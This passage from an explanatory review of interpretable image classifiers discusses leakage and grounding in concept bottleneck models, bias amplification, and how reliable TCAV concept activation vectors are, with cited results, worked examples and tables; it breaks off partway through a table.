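*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Almudévar and colleagues, attributes the problem to the usual training objective, which rewards each score for containing everything about its concept but never explicitly penalises it for containing anything else. In the worst case, a score could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective. The drop in leakage at higher λ suggests that ordinary concept training restrains the scores somewhat, but it does not guarantee that they carry only the concept.

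To fix this, the researchers add a penalty based on how badly the true concept predicts the score. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty amounts to the squared distance between the score and a fixed target, +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. In the sparrow example, every bird has a streaked breast, so the penalty pulls both species towards the same score. Training also adds random noise to the scores, which blurs any small differences that remain. The fixed targets also simplify corrections, because a user can mark a concept as present by entering +3 instead of a percentile of the training logits.

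To test this, Almudévar and colleagues left some attributes off the concept list and measured how much information the scores carried about them beyond what the listed concepts provided. The table gives this extra information as a share of the total uncertainty about the omitted attributes, for CUB and for MPI3D, a set of images of simple objects.

| Model | MPI3D: omitted information | MPI3D: class accuracy | CUB: omitted information | CUB: class accuracy |
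|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Low penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| High penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On MPI3D, the ordinary bottleneck had almost perfect accuracy even though its concepts carried little information about the class. Once the penalty had removed the leaked information, accuracy fell to about the level of an autoregressive hard model, which scored 24.2%. The lost accuracy had come from leakage, so an auditor could take a sharp drop under the penalty as a sign that the concept list is inadequate. The effect on CUB was much smaller, and its size is uncertain because results varied between training runs. The researchers acknowledge that removing all the extra information remains difficult on varied, realistic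 images.

### Gender bias through a bottleneck

A bottleneck might stop a classifier from using a person's gender, because the label predictor receives scores for things like stoves and ladders and never sees the person's face. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 20,792 photographs of people doing 200 activities, such as frying or pedalling. A language model proposed the concepts and CLIP scored them.

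Their measure, bias amplification, comes from *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018). It is how much better someone could guess a person's gender from the activities the classifier predicts than from the true activities, after random errors have made the true activities as inaccurate as the classifier. This comparison accounts for some activities being more common among men or women in the photographs. Bias amplification was 8.68% for a network without a bottleneck and 8.19% for one with a bottleneck, while accuracy fell from 44.1% to 41.5%.

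Tong and colleagues then removed the concepts most associated with gender, such as "a necktie" and "a blouse", and retrained the model. To their surprise, bias did not fall. They suggest that the new model picked up gender from the remaining scores. This could happen because many small contributions can together change a prediction. For one photograph of frying, 332 concepts contributed to the prediction, and the smallest 307 contributions added up to about as much as the largest eight. When they kept only the top 25, the prediction changed from "frying" to "cooking".

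Keeping only the strongest concept scores for each image reduced bias amplification to 7.84%. Also penalising the classifier when a second network could recover gender from its output reduced it to 6.29%. The same penalty reduced bias amplification to 7.21% in the network without a bottleneck, so most of the improvement didn't depend on concepts.

The study did not measure leakage directly. Another possible explanation is that many ordinary objects really do appear more often with men or with women in these photographs, in which case even perfectly accurate concepts would reveal gender. Either way, checking the list of concepts for suspicious names can't establish that such a model ignores gender.

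### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake because real concept lists are almost always incomplete. Without leakage, a model with an incomplete list loses accuracy, and few people will adopt an inaccurate model just because it is easier to interpret.

The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first is sufficiency, meaning that the leaked part of the representation, R, contains all the information about the class that the image holds and the concepts lack:

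I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

The second is localisation, meaning that the model's information about a concept is stored in the part that a correction changes. Espinosa Zarlenga encourages both by adding a loss that is large when the model predicts the wrong class after every concept has been corrected. Sufficiency follows from this loss under certain assumptions. Localisation is harder to guarantee, but the paper argues that it tends to follow because networks are biased towards simple solutions, and reading the corrected concept from its existing location is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

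The main test used CUB with 22 concepts instead of 112. A model with 500 additional unnamed variables reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck. It predicted the concepts about as well as the bottleneck did and responded better to corrections. It also seemed to use the concepts in a similar way. Of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species, the two models shared 4.3 on average, nearly as many as two bottlenecks trained from different random starting points.

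The short list probably accounts for only part of the gap in accuracy. Parisini and colleagues also cut CUB to 22 concepts, and a label predictor that received the concepts' true values was 84% accurate. Much of the bottleneck's shortfall may therefore come from mistakes in predicting the concepts, or from its linear label predictor.

The comparison of weights also gives an auditor only limited reassurance. The overlap held when the paper compared more or fewer of the top weights, but the bottleneck has only 22 weights for each species, while the leaky model has 522. Most of the leaky model's weights therefore have no counterpart in the bottleneck, and the photograph of frying shows that hundreds of small contributions can matter as much as a few large ones. The 500 unnamed variables are the most likely source of the leaky model's extra accuracy.

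The sufficiency condition is a bigger problem. In DeGrave and colleagues' X-ray data, the style of the laterality marker helped to predict the label. If the named concepts were all lung findings, the marker would be part of the image information that the concepts lack, so a model that satisfied the condition would have to carry it. Localisation wouldn't prevent this, because the marker could be encoded in R while each lung finding still responded properly to corrections. Leakage can be benign by this definition and still let a shortcut drive the predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but sets them aside because any neural network can learn them. That is reasonable when comparing model designs, but finding shortcuts is often the purpose of an audit.

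Parisini and colleagues take the opposite view of incomplete concept lists. They recommend concluding that a task doesn't suit a concept-based model if the true concepts don't predict the class well and nobody can supply more. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes an intermediate position, treating leakage about the class as useful if well controlled and leakage between concepts as always undesirable.

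An auditor's ability to control leakage depends largely on where the extra information is. If it is in separate variables, as in Espinosa Zarlenga's 500-variable model, the auditor can switch them off and count how many predictions change, as Debot and Marra do. If it is in the difference between scores of 0.6 and 0.9 for "streaked breast", the auditor has no separate variable to switch off. Rounding both scores to "yes" removes this difference, but a label predictor trained on the graded scores may then fail, as the geometric-shapes model did.

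## Do concept scores respond to the visual features they name?

A concept score is grounded if it depends on the part of the image that shows the concept. A score can be correct and free of leakage without being grounded. Suppose every training photograph of a brown thrasher, a bird with a curved beak, has the label "curved beak". The concept predictor can learn to recognise thrashers by their reddish-brown backs and predict "curved beak" for all of them, even when a leaf covers the beak.

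A concept score that does not depend on the visual feature it names can hide a shortcut. For example, if a chest X-ray model based its score for a lung finding on the laterality marker, an auditor reading the scores would see a plausible medical explanation.

### Faults in the bird labels

Koh and colleagues' version of the CUB bird dataset makes it easy for a model to learn concept scores that don't depend on the features they name. Every image of a species has the same 112 concept labels, set by majority vote within that species. A model that recognises the species can therefore recall the labels and reach 100% concept accuracy without detecting beaks or wings.

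In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared these species labels with the original labels for each photograph. The two agreed on about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. Keeping only the labels the crowdworkers were most certain of raised agreement to just 84% and discarded almost half the pairs. Some disagreements arise because a body part is out of view, and others because the vote erases differences between males and females or because a worker made a mistake, such as describing the tail in a photograph that shows only the head.

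Agreement is much lower for concepts that a species is supposed to have. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) found that, across 17 attributes, when the species label was "yes", the label for the individual photograph was also "yes" only 57.5% of the time.

Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can get well above 82% concept accuracy on the species labels only by predicting features that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph. This limit is slightly too strict, because some of the disagreement between the species labels and workers' labels for individual photographs is worker error. In their own tests, models trained on the labels for individual photographs matched the species labels 84% of the time, but matched new labels for individual photographs only 80% of the time. Still, 84% is far below the 95% or more usually reported for bottleneck models.

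The researchers also measured how well the concepts predict the species. They gave three kinds of classifier the true concept labels for each photograph, without the image, and the best one identified the species 37.5% of the time. Guessing would be right 0.5% of the time, while bottleneck models often exceed 70%. The 37.5% is a reference point, not an upper limit, because the labels contain errors and record only "yes" or "no", while an image can also show degree, such as how curved a beak is. Even so, the gap between 37.5% and 70% is large enough to need an explanation.

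### Where the extra accuracy comes from

In concept embedding models, some of the information used to predict the species bypasses the concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues froze each trained model and fitted a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the species from the scores alone. When concepts were labeled by species, an embedding model was 76.9% accurate and the probe 69.7%. When they were labeled for each photograph, the gap was wider, with the model at 67.5% and the probe at 52.2%. A probe on the embedding vectors came within two percentage points of the model's accuracy in both cases, so the information missing from the scores was in the vectors.

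For an ordinary bottleneck, the gaps were only 3.6 and 1.0 points. Its label predictor receives nothing except the scores, so these gaps may exist just because the predictor was trained with the network and the probe was added afterwards.

The researchers then asked how information about the species gets into the scores. They varied the receptive field, which is the area of the image that can affect a given activation. In ResNet50, a standard network, it covers most or all of the 224-pixel-wide image, so a score for "curved beak" can depend on the whole bird. In a BagNet, each activation depends on one small square patch. The test models scored every concept at every position and kept each concept's highest score. The researchers trained these models on concept labels only, then used a probe to predict the species from the scores.

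| Receptive field | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Limiting each activation to a 33-pixel patch removed most of the accuracy above the 37.5% reference. Some of this loss is expected because a small patch may not show a whole wing pattern, and concept accuracy fell too. The 33-pixel model's concept scores carried about as much information about the species as the true concepts do, though not necessarily the same information.

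Joint training restored some of the species information. It raised the 33-pixel model's species accuracy from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%. Making all the concepts share one set of features lowered both kinds of accuracy.

Another route is the overall size of the activations. A concept score is usually a weighted sum of activations, which can be written as

score = ‖w‖ × ‖g‖ × cos θ

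Here g is the vector of activations, w is the vector of weights for the concept, ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector, and θ is the angle between the two vectors. Only the angle measures how well the activations match the concept. In an ordinary bottleneck, however, the two lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in scores. When the researchers fixed both lengths, concept accuracy barely changed, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%.

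### When the head stands in for the tail

Saralajew and colleagues used 33-pixel patches, so they could trace each concept score to the patch that produced it. CUB records where 15 body parts are in each photograph. The researchers counted how often the patch lay within about 34 pixels of the correct part, using only cases where the concept was present, the part was visible and the model answered correctly.

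| Part the concept describes | Trained on species labels | Trained on labels for each photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Head or beak | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

The model trained on species labels based most of its body, wing and tail scores on the head. The head is highly distinctive of the species, so when every photograph of a species has the same tail label, recognising the head is enough to predict that label. Training on labels for individual photographs reduced the problem, but the results for tails and legs remained close to zero.

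A stricter test used pairs of concepts that apply the same description to different parts, such as a yellow wing and a yellow breast. The patch was nearer to the correct part 52% of the time with species labels and 57% with labels for each photograph, compared with 50% by chance.

The researchers also ran a test that doesn't require small patches. They blurred the body part that a concept describes, measured how far the concept's score fell, and repeated this with a random area and with an unrelated part. A grounded score should fall most when its own part is blurred. In a concept embedding model, blurring that part lowered the score by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than blurring a random area and 0.003 more than blurring an unrelated part. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. An auditor comparing the scores before and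 after would have had little idea why the prediction changed.

Blurring in general may cause some of those changes. The flat scores also result partly from the labels, since a species-level label stays "yes" when the part is out of view, so the model isn't trained to lower the score.

The 33-pixel model was more responsive, with an average fall of 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1. But its scores for head concepts fell by 0.755 when the head was blurred, while its scores for other concepts fell by only 0.135 when the part they describe was blurred.

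Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one dataset, that they did not try every combination of design choices, and that replacing ResNet50 with a BagNet changes more than the receptive field. The two models in the blurring test also used different networks, image cropping and score scales, so 0.034 and 0.437 are not directly comparable.

### Birds with one feature changed

Bader and colleagues' dataset, SUB, contains 38,400 synthetic images of 33 CUB species. Each image shows a bird with one feature replaced rather than hidden, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

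Image generators asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown often produce an ordinary blue jay. The researchers therefore generated two images side by side, one of the jay and one of a bird with a yellow crown. The generator starts from random noise and removes it in steps. In the early steps, the method averaged the noise estimates for the two images wherever they were similar, which carried the yellow crown over to the jay. Later steps let the images diverge. A vision-language model selected the best 50 of every 500 images, and people checked samples of the results.

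Volunteers identified the new feature 94.0% of the time. An independently trained bottleneck, which was 95.9% accurate on the same attributes in CUB's own test photographs, detected the new feature in 40.8% of images and still predicted the removed feature in 48.4%. One would expect this if the model classified the bird as a blue jay and then output the labels for blue jays.

The best model, a concept embedding model, detected the new feature in 45.7% of images and reported the missing one in 12.8%. The difference between these rates shows that the model responded to the change, though far less reliably than people did. Bader and colleagues point out that every bottleneck detected the new feature less often than the 50% expected by chance. That comparison can mislead, because a model that almost always answers "no" will detect few new features however well grounded it is. One model, for example,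 detected 0.39% of new features and never reported a missing one.

Even models trained on labels for individual photographs detected the new feature in at most 32.8% of images. CLIP and similar vision-language models, given the easier task of choosing from a list of options, were right 39% to 47% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing and 92% for people. Many bottleneck models use CLIP to score concepts without human labels, so they may have the same weakness.

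The images are synthetic, and some errors may come from their unfamiliar appearance. But unfamiliarity alone would not explain why a model kept predicting a blue crown for a bird that had a yellow one.

### Changes outside the relevant region

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept's local region as the smallest part of the image that is enough to predict the concept. A model respects locality if changes outside that region do not affect the concept's score.

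The researchers first used simple images in which each position held either a triangle or a square, chosen independently, so the models could not learn to predict one shape from another. The models identified every shape correctly. Yet the most disruptive changes the researchers found outside a concept's region moved its score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers.

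Such changes produce images that a model would not normally be given. Covering a shape gave a more reassuring result. In a seven-layer bottleneck, it changed that shape's score by 0.50 on average and the scores for other shapes by 0.05.

On CUB, the difference between covering the relevant part and covering an unrelated part almost disappeared, with score changes of 0.113 and 0.107. A model could still predict a tail's colour when a black disc covered the tail. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, the changes were 0.144 and 0.095.

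Raman and colleagues recommend embedding models and a related probabilistic design, partly because their scores changed less. For the embedding model on CUB, the two figures were 0.035 and 0.034. Saralajew and colleagues interpret the same numbers as a sign that the scores ignore the relevant part. This interpretation seems more convincing, because a score that never changed would be stable under irrelevant changes but useless as a report of what the image shows.

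Correlations between concepts make this possible. Suppose every bird has one of several crown colours, and each crown colour goes with a particular beak shape at least 97% of the time. A predictor that uses only the crown will then be wrong about the beak at most 3% of the time. Raman and colleagues give a general bound on the error of a predictor that uses only such clues:

error ≤ α + (1 − β)ˢ

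Here α is the highest rate at which any clue misleads, s is the number of clues, and β is the share of images that contain the rarest clue. The last term accounts for images that contain no clue. The bound requires clues that don't overlap much, since ten clues that always appear together cover no more images than one.

### Six models on three datasets

Alshami and colleagues designed CBM-Bench to test properties that accuracy doesn't reveal. They compared six models trained with concept labels: an ordinary bottleneck, an embedding model, the model with a penalty on extra information, and three hard models (one autoregressive and two stochastic). Besides CUB, they used PartImageNet (40 concepts, 158 classes) and Pascal-Part (89 concepts, 20 classes). The concepts in both are object parts such as "fish tail" or "wheel".

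To measure localisation, the researchers made a Grad-CAM heatmap for each concept and calculated the share of its total heat that fell inside the annotated region. A heatmap spread evenly over the image would score the region's share of the image area, so the table includes the average region size, calculated from the sizes they list for the training images.

| | CUB | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
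|---|---|---|---|
| Heat inside the region | 26–40% | 11–17% | 6–7% |
| Average region size | about 12% | about 7% | about 5% |
| Class accuracy, hard models | 72–73% | 9–10% | 52–70% |
| Class accuracy, soft models | 70–74% | 71–75% | 80–83% |
| Class accuracy, no bottleneck | 73% | 77% | 89% |

On Pascal-Part, the heatmaps were barely better than uniform heatmaps, although concept accuracy was at least 96% for five of the six models. On CUB, the listed regions are outlines of whole birds. If those are the regions used for scoring, even the best model placed about 60% of its heat outside the bird.

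The values depend on the heatmap method. Guided Grad-CAM, which produces finer maps, put 53% to 68% of the heat inside the region on CUB. On the same dataset, a third method's ranking of the six models was unrelated to the ranking from either of the other two methods. The scores are therefore a poor basis for choosing between models, but localisation on Pascal-Part was weak under all three methods.

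Hard concepts had almost no leakage, but they did not fix grounding. On the SUB images, the hard models detected the new feature 31% to 34% of the time, and the soft models 28% to 33%. The embedding model lost the advantage it had in Bader and colleagues' test, detecting 33% of new features and reporting 48% of missing ones as present. The earlier result may therefore have depended on how that model was trained.

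Using hard concepts instead of soft ones reduced class accuracy by an amount that depended on the concept list, and the loss was negligible on CUB. On PartImageNet, a classifier given the true concepts was only about 12% accurate, and the hard models came close to that limit. The soft models were 71% to 75% accurate, which must have come mostly from information the concepts don't express. On Pascal-Part, hard models were at least ten points less accurate than soft ones, though some of that gap may be because hard models are difficult to train.

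Three other measures complete the comparison:

- Purity is high when each true concept matches one predicted concept much better than any other. Hard models did better on it.
- Output completeness tracks class accuracy as the most important concepts are removed one by one. On CUB, average accuracy over this process was 47% for the embedding model and at most 11% for the others, which suggests that its predictions draw on information spread across many concepts.
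- Semantic coherence measures whether the highlighted regions for a concept look alike from image to image. It was 46% to 52% on CUB and 34% to 40% on Pascal-Part.

CBM-Bench also covers five models that find their own concepts, three of them with sparse autoencoders. These concepts have no annotated regions, so the benchmark tests whether the image areas that most strongly activate a concept form separate visual groups. On 5,000 COCO photographs, they did for 33% to 65% of concepts, depending on the model. In a study with 45 participants, this measure correlated at 0.51 with people's judgments of whether a concept mixed several meanings, compared with 0.18 for an older measure based on text descriptions.

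### Dataset or method?

Better training data can make concept scores depend on the features they name, without any change to the model. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary concept bottleneck models on images of three playing cards, with one concept for each card. When the card combinations varied and the labels were accurate, 70% to 80% of the positive evidence for a concept in the heatmaps was usually on the correct card.

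The researchers then gave each class one fixed hand, as CUB gives each species one set of labels. Concept accuracy was still 99.99%, but most heatmaps no longer matched the right card. The two and four of hearts, for example, always appeared together, so nothing in training showed which name belonged to which card. The four of clubs appeared in two hands, and the model located it correctly.

The species labels in CUB are therefore a fault of the dataset, and they explain much of the reliance on the head. PartImageNet's short concept list is also a dataset fault. But relabelling can't remove every correlation. Cardinals have both a crest and a thick beak, so a model trained on perfectly labelled photographs of them could still use one feature to predict the other. Raman and colleagues found that scores became more stable as the training images covered more combinations of concepts, but photographs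 can supply only combinations that occur in nature.

Other failures come from the method. Embedding vectors let information bypass the concept scores whichever labels are used, and the bypass was larger with labels for individual photographs. Joint training rewards the model for encoding the class in its concept scores. Standard concept training rewards only correct concept predictions, so when several parts of an image predict a concept equally well, the model has no reason to rely on the part the concept names.

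### Correcting an ungrounded score

Interventions rely on a concept score having the same meaning for the person and the label predictor. Saralajew and colleagues explain why this assumption can fail. If the "curved beak" score actually tracks the species, the label predictor learns to use it as evidence about the species. A birdwatcher who corrects the score after examining the beak then enters a value that describes the beak instead.

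The simulated corrections on CUB probably hide this problem. When researchers replace a predicted score with the species label, they give the model information about what is typical of the true species, even if the photograph doesn't show it. A real user who can't see the bird's tail couldn't provide that information.

Ungrounded scores may also be wrong together. If a bird's unusual head leads the model to predict the wrong species, the scores for its wings, belly and tail may all be wrong. Correcting one score does not correct the others, or the scores for the next photograph. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that changing a score does not change the evidence the concept predictor has learned to use.

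How much damage this does in practice is still unclear. Saralajew and colleagues tested whether scores are grounded, but not whether corrections fail when the scores are ungrounded. Alshami and colleagues propose an "intervention risk" that adds up leakage, poor localisation and low purity, but they present it as a rule of thumb, and uncertainty in the heatmaps makes it uncertain too.

Yan and colleagues try to make each concept score depend on the right part of the image by training with annotated regions. Their model computes a map for each concept and averages it to get the score. Training favors maps that are positive inside the annotated region and low outside it. It also favors scores that fall more when that region is disrupted than when another part of similar size is. On six datasets, the model beat the best of twelve other bottlenecks by 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points on a measure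 of whether the evidence for a concept peaks near the right part. It still led by 3.4 to 29.3 points when only 5% of the training images had concept labels and regions.

The measure is close to what the training rewards, so some improvement is unsurprising. Annotated regions also specify where the evidence should be, but not which property of the region matters. A score for "curved beak" could come entirely from the beak and still respond to its colour rather than its shape. To detect that, an auditor would need images in which the beak's shape changes but its colour doesn't.

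## How can a concept be tested in a model that is already trained?

Most image classifiers have no concept scores to read or correct, because their developers trained them on class labels alone. A post-hoc method tests such a classifier without changing it. Kim and colleagues introduced the best-known post-hoc method for concepts, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). An auditor chooses a concept and finds a direction in one layer's activations to represent it. TCAV then measures how often a small step in that direction raises the logit for a class.

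### From example images to a direction

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras. The auditor collects pictures of striped things and random pictures. Neither set has to come from the training data. In one test, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search.

The network turns each picture into a list of activations at the chosen layer. A linear classifier then learns a weight for each activation to separate the striped pictures from the random ones. The vector of these weights, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector (CAV). It is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets and points towards the striped pictures.

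The auditor can test the linear classifier on pictures it wasn't trained on. High accuracy shows that the layer encodes something that separates the two sets, but that may not be the concept the auditor intended. An easy way to check what a vector represents is to sort pictures by how closely their activations match it. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes this way using a vector for "CEO". The top three were pinstripes, so the vector probably reflected suits and ties.

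### From a direction to a score

The next step is to find out whether the zebra logit responds to the vector. For an image x with activations a at the chosen layer, Kim and colleagues calculate

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

Here h is the function that turns the layer's activations into the zebra logit, ∇h(a) is its gradient, and v is the concept activation vector. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. S(x), called the directional derivative or sensitivity, is the rate at which the logit changes as the activations move along v.

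Suppose the layer has only two activations, the gradient for one zebra photograph is (2, −1) and the vector for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8). Then

S = 2 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 0.4

A step of 0.01 along the vector raises the zebra logit by about 0.004, so this photograph counts as a vote for stripes. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images that vote this way:

TCAV = (number of zebra images with S > 0) ÷ (number of zebra images)

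A score near 1 means that the direction raises the logit for almost every zebra, and a score near 0 means that it raises the logit for almost none. The score depends only on the sign of S, so sensitivities of 0.001 and 10 count equally, and a score of 1.0 doesn't mean that the effect is large.

The sign of the photograph's sensitivity to stripes also depends on which random pictures the auditor picked. If another selection turns the vector by only 13 degrees, to (0.4, 0.917), the sensitivity becomes negative, at 2 × 0.4 − 0.917, or about −0.12.

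### Guarding against chance results

Kim and colleagues' repeated runs with different random pictures end in a t-test, which compares the mean score with 0.5, the score they expect if the concept has no consistent effect:

t = (mean score − 0.5) ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √number of runs)

A value of t far from zero in either direction is unlikely to be due to chance. Running several tests makes a false positive more likely, so they also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold by the number of tests. They divide by two, which would turn a threshold of 0.05 into 0.025. An auditor who tried 20 concepts at five layers would run 100 tests and need a threshold of 0.0005. At 0.05, about five of those tests would pass by chance even if no concept had any effect.

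The test filtered out some misleading results. In GoogLeNet, a widely used image classifier, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras at one layer, but its vectors failed the test.

Passing is a fairly weak result, however. Suppose the scores average 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With ten runs t is 0.8, which is not significant, but with 500 runs it is 5.6, which is significant even though the effect is just as slight. The test also can't detect when a vector partly represents something else, such as animals, because the striped pictures stay the same in every run and only the random ones change.

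### Early evidence

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on the captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers that online workers had struggled to judge from saliency maps. The researchers trained four networks on these pictures, each with a different probability that a random word replaced the correct caption.

For cabs, accuracy without captions showed that all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV scores matched this result. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. TCAV did better than the workers, but this was an easy case because the researchers could make examples of captions by scrambling all the other pixels. Few pairs of real concepts can be separated so cleanly.

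On ordinary photographs, many results matched common sense. For example, "red" was relevant to fire engines and "striped" to zebras. Other results pointed to bias. "Female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and a racial category was relevant to "ping-pong ball", although neither network had been given labels for gender or race.

The researchers also examined a classifier that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For level 4, TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors look for and low for an irrelevant one. For level 1, the score was also fairly high for a type of aneurysm more typical of level 2, which may explain why the classifier often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. A doctor who saw the results said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight at level 1. But nobody tested the explanation by changing the model to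 see whether the mistakes went away.

### Different answers at different layers

An auditor has to choose a layer, and the choice can reverse the result. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied this with Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes that lets researchers choose which concepts define each class. According to TCAV, the concept "cross" raised the logit for the class "solid red squares" at one layer and lowered it at the next. The linear classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate at every layer, so poor concept vectors don't explain the contradiction.

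Part of the explanation is mathematical. Let f be the part of the network between two layers. Vectors v₁ and v₂ have the same effect on the network only if

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

for every set of activations a. A step along v₁ must therefore always cause the same shift in the later layer, whatever the image. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this requires f to be a linear function plus one that repeats exactly with every step of v₁. A real network is very unlikely to have that form, so vectors from two layers generally stand for different versions of a concept.

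To measure how often layers disagree, Nicolson and colleagues counted the layers whose significant scores fell above and below the score for random vectors. Their consistency measure is 1 if all the layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.841 on Elements and 0.868 for a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The layers rarely split evenly, but at least a quarter of them disagreed with the rest in 23% of cases on Elements and 14% on ImageNet. *E-TCAV* (2026) also reports disagreement between layers. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers. An auditor can then see that there is a conflict, but not which layer to believe.

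### Directions that mix concepts

A concept activation vector can also pick up other concepts that are correlated with the one it is named after. Suppose a layer's first activation tracks triangles, its second tracks the colour red, and the logit for "striped triangle" depends only on the first, so its gradient is (1, 0). If red things are usually triangles, the vector for "red" might be (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is then 0.6 for every image and the TCAV score for "red" is 1.0, even though redness has no effect on the logit.

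Nicolson and colleagues produced this mistake in a trained network. In one version of Elements, every combination of colour and shape was equally likely, and only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores for the class "striped triangles". In another version, triangles were the only shape that could be red, and "red" had a high score too. The network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so the researchers think it is unlikely to have used colour. But redness could still have raised the logit slightly without changing any answers. TCAV ignores the size of the effect, so the score can't show whether the network used colour slightly or not at all.

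Concepts that exclude each other also become mixed. An object in Elements has only one colour, and the vector for "red" pointed partly away from "blue" and "green". A high score for "red" might therefore mean only that blue counts against the class.

A vector can also encode position. In a convolutional network, a layer's activations form a grid that roughly follows the layout of the image. A vector trained on pictures with stripes on the left gives most of its weight to the left of the grid, so stripes on the right contribute little to the score. An auditor can check for this by plotting the length of the vector at each grid position.

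This can be useful if the auditor does it on purpose. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the vectors for stripes and triangles on the left had high scores, while those for stripes and triangles on the right often had no significant effect. The comparison showed that the network took position into account.

### A plausible result from poor vectors

Nicolson and colleagues then applied these checks to a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer. They made vectors for medical signs, such as irregular streaks, and for possible shortcuts, such as a ruler in the picture. The results looked reassuring at first, because irregular or atypical signs had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and the scores for many signs agreed across layers.

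However, the linear classifiers behind those medical vectors were only 50% to 65% accurate, and guessing would give 50%. The researchers replaced the random pictures with ones that an expert had marked as lacking the sign, and accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%. But the new vectors for opposite signs resembled each other. The vector for "regular vascular structures" was more similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other, probably because both used the same comparison pictures. The researchers concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful scores for the medical signs, although the two sets produced similar scores. An auditor who looked only at the scores could have reported that the classifier relies on the same signs as doctors.

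The vectors for possible shortcuts came from better linear classifiers, which were 80% to 90% accurate, but the results were still unclear. "Ruler" seemed to raise the melanoma logit at one layer and lower it at another, and the classifiers at those layers were almost equally accurate.

### Why more examples may not settle the score

*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) shows that, with enough random pictures, the random variation between runs disappears from the vector but not always from the score. Under mild conditions, the vector's variance falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures, and the variance of each image's sensitivity falls at the same rate.

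The variance of the TCAV score usually levelled off instead, in tests with photographs, tables, text and vision-language models. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this mainly to borderline images, whose true sensitivity is at or near zero. Suppose the true sensitivity is exactly zero for one zebra image. Using more pictures might shrink the estimate from ±0.3 to ±0.003, but the chance of a positive vote stays at about half. The images also share one vector, so many borderline votes can flip together. An auditor might get a score of 0.7 on one run and 0.5 on the next.

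Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend splitting the random pictures among several runs and averaging the scores, as Kim and colleagues did. The variance of the average falls in proportion to the number of runs. To compute the vector, they recommend subtracting the average activations of the random pictures from those of the concept pictures. This is much faster than training a linear classifier and at least as stable for the same computing time. *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (2026) uses a vector of this kind to test how landscape features such as roads affect predictions of where insects live.

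### A smooth vote

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, change the vote instead. An image with a sensitivity near zero gives little evidence either way, so they let it cast a vote near 0.5 instead of forcing it to 0 or 1:

vote = Φ(κ × S / τ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. τ is the standard deviation that the image's sensitivity would have if the auditor re-estimated the vector from new examples. The auditor can calculate it from the gradient and the spread of the example activations, without repeated runs. κ controls how steep the curve is. The new score is the average vote over the class.

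Schnoor and colleagues suggest two values for κ. With κ = 1, the vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same expected value as the average of s ordinary runs that use the same examples.

The table compares these votes, assuming τ is 0.5, for the zebra photograph, whose sensitivity changed from 0.4 to −0.12. The last column applies the formulas in *α-TCAV* to an image with a true sensitivity of zero.

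| Type of vote | Vote at 0.4 | Vote at −0.12 | Standard deviation for a neutral image |
|---|---|---|---|
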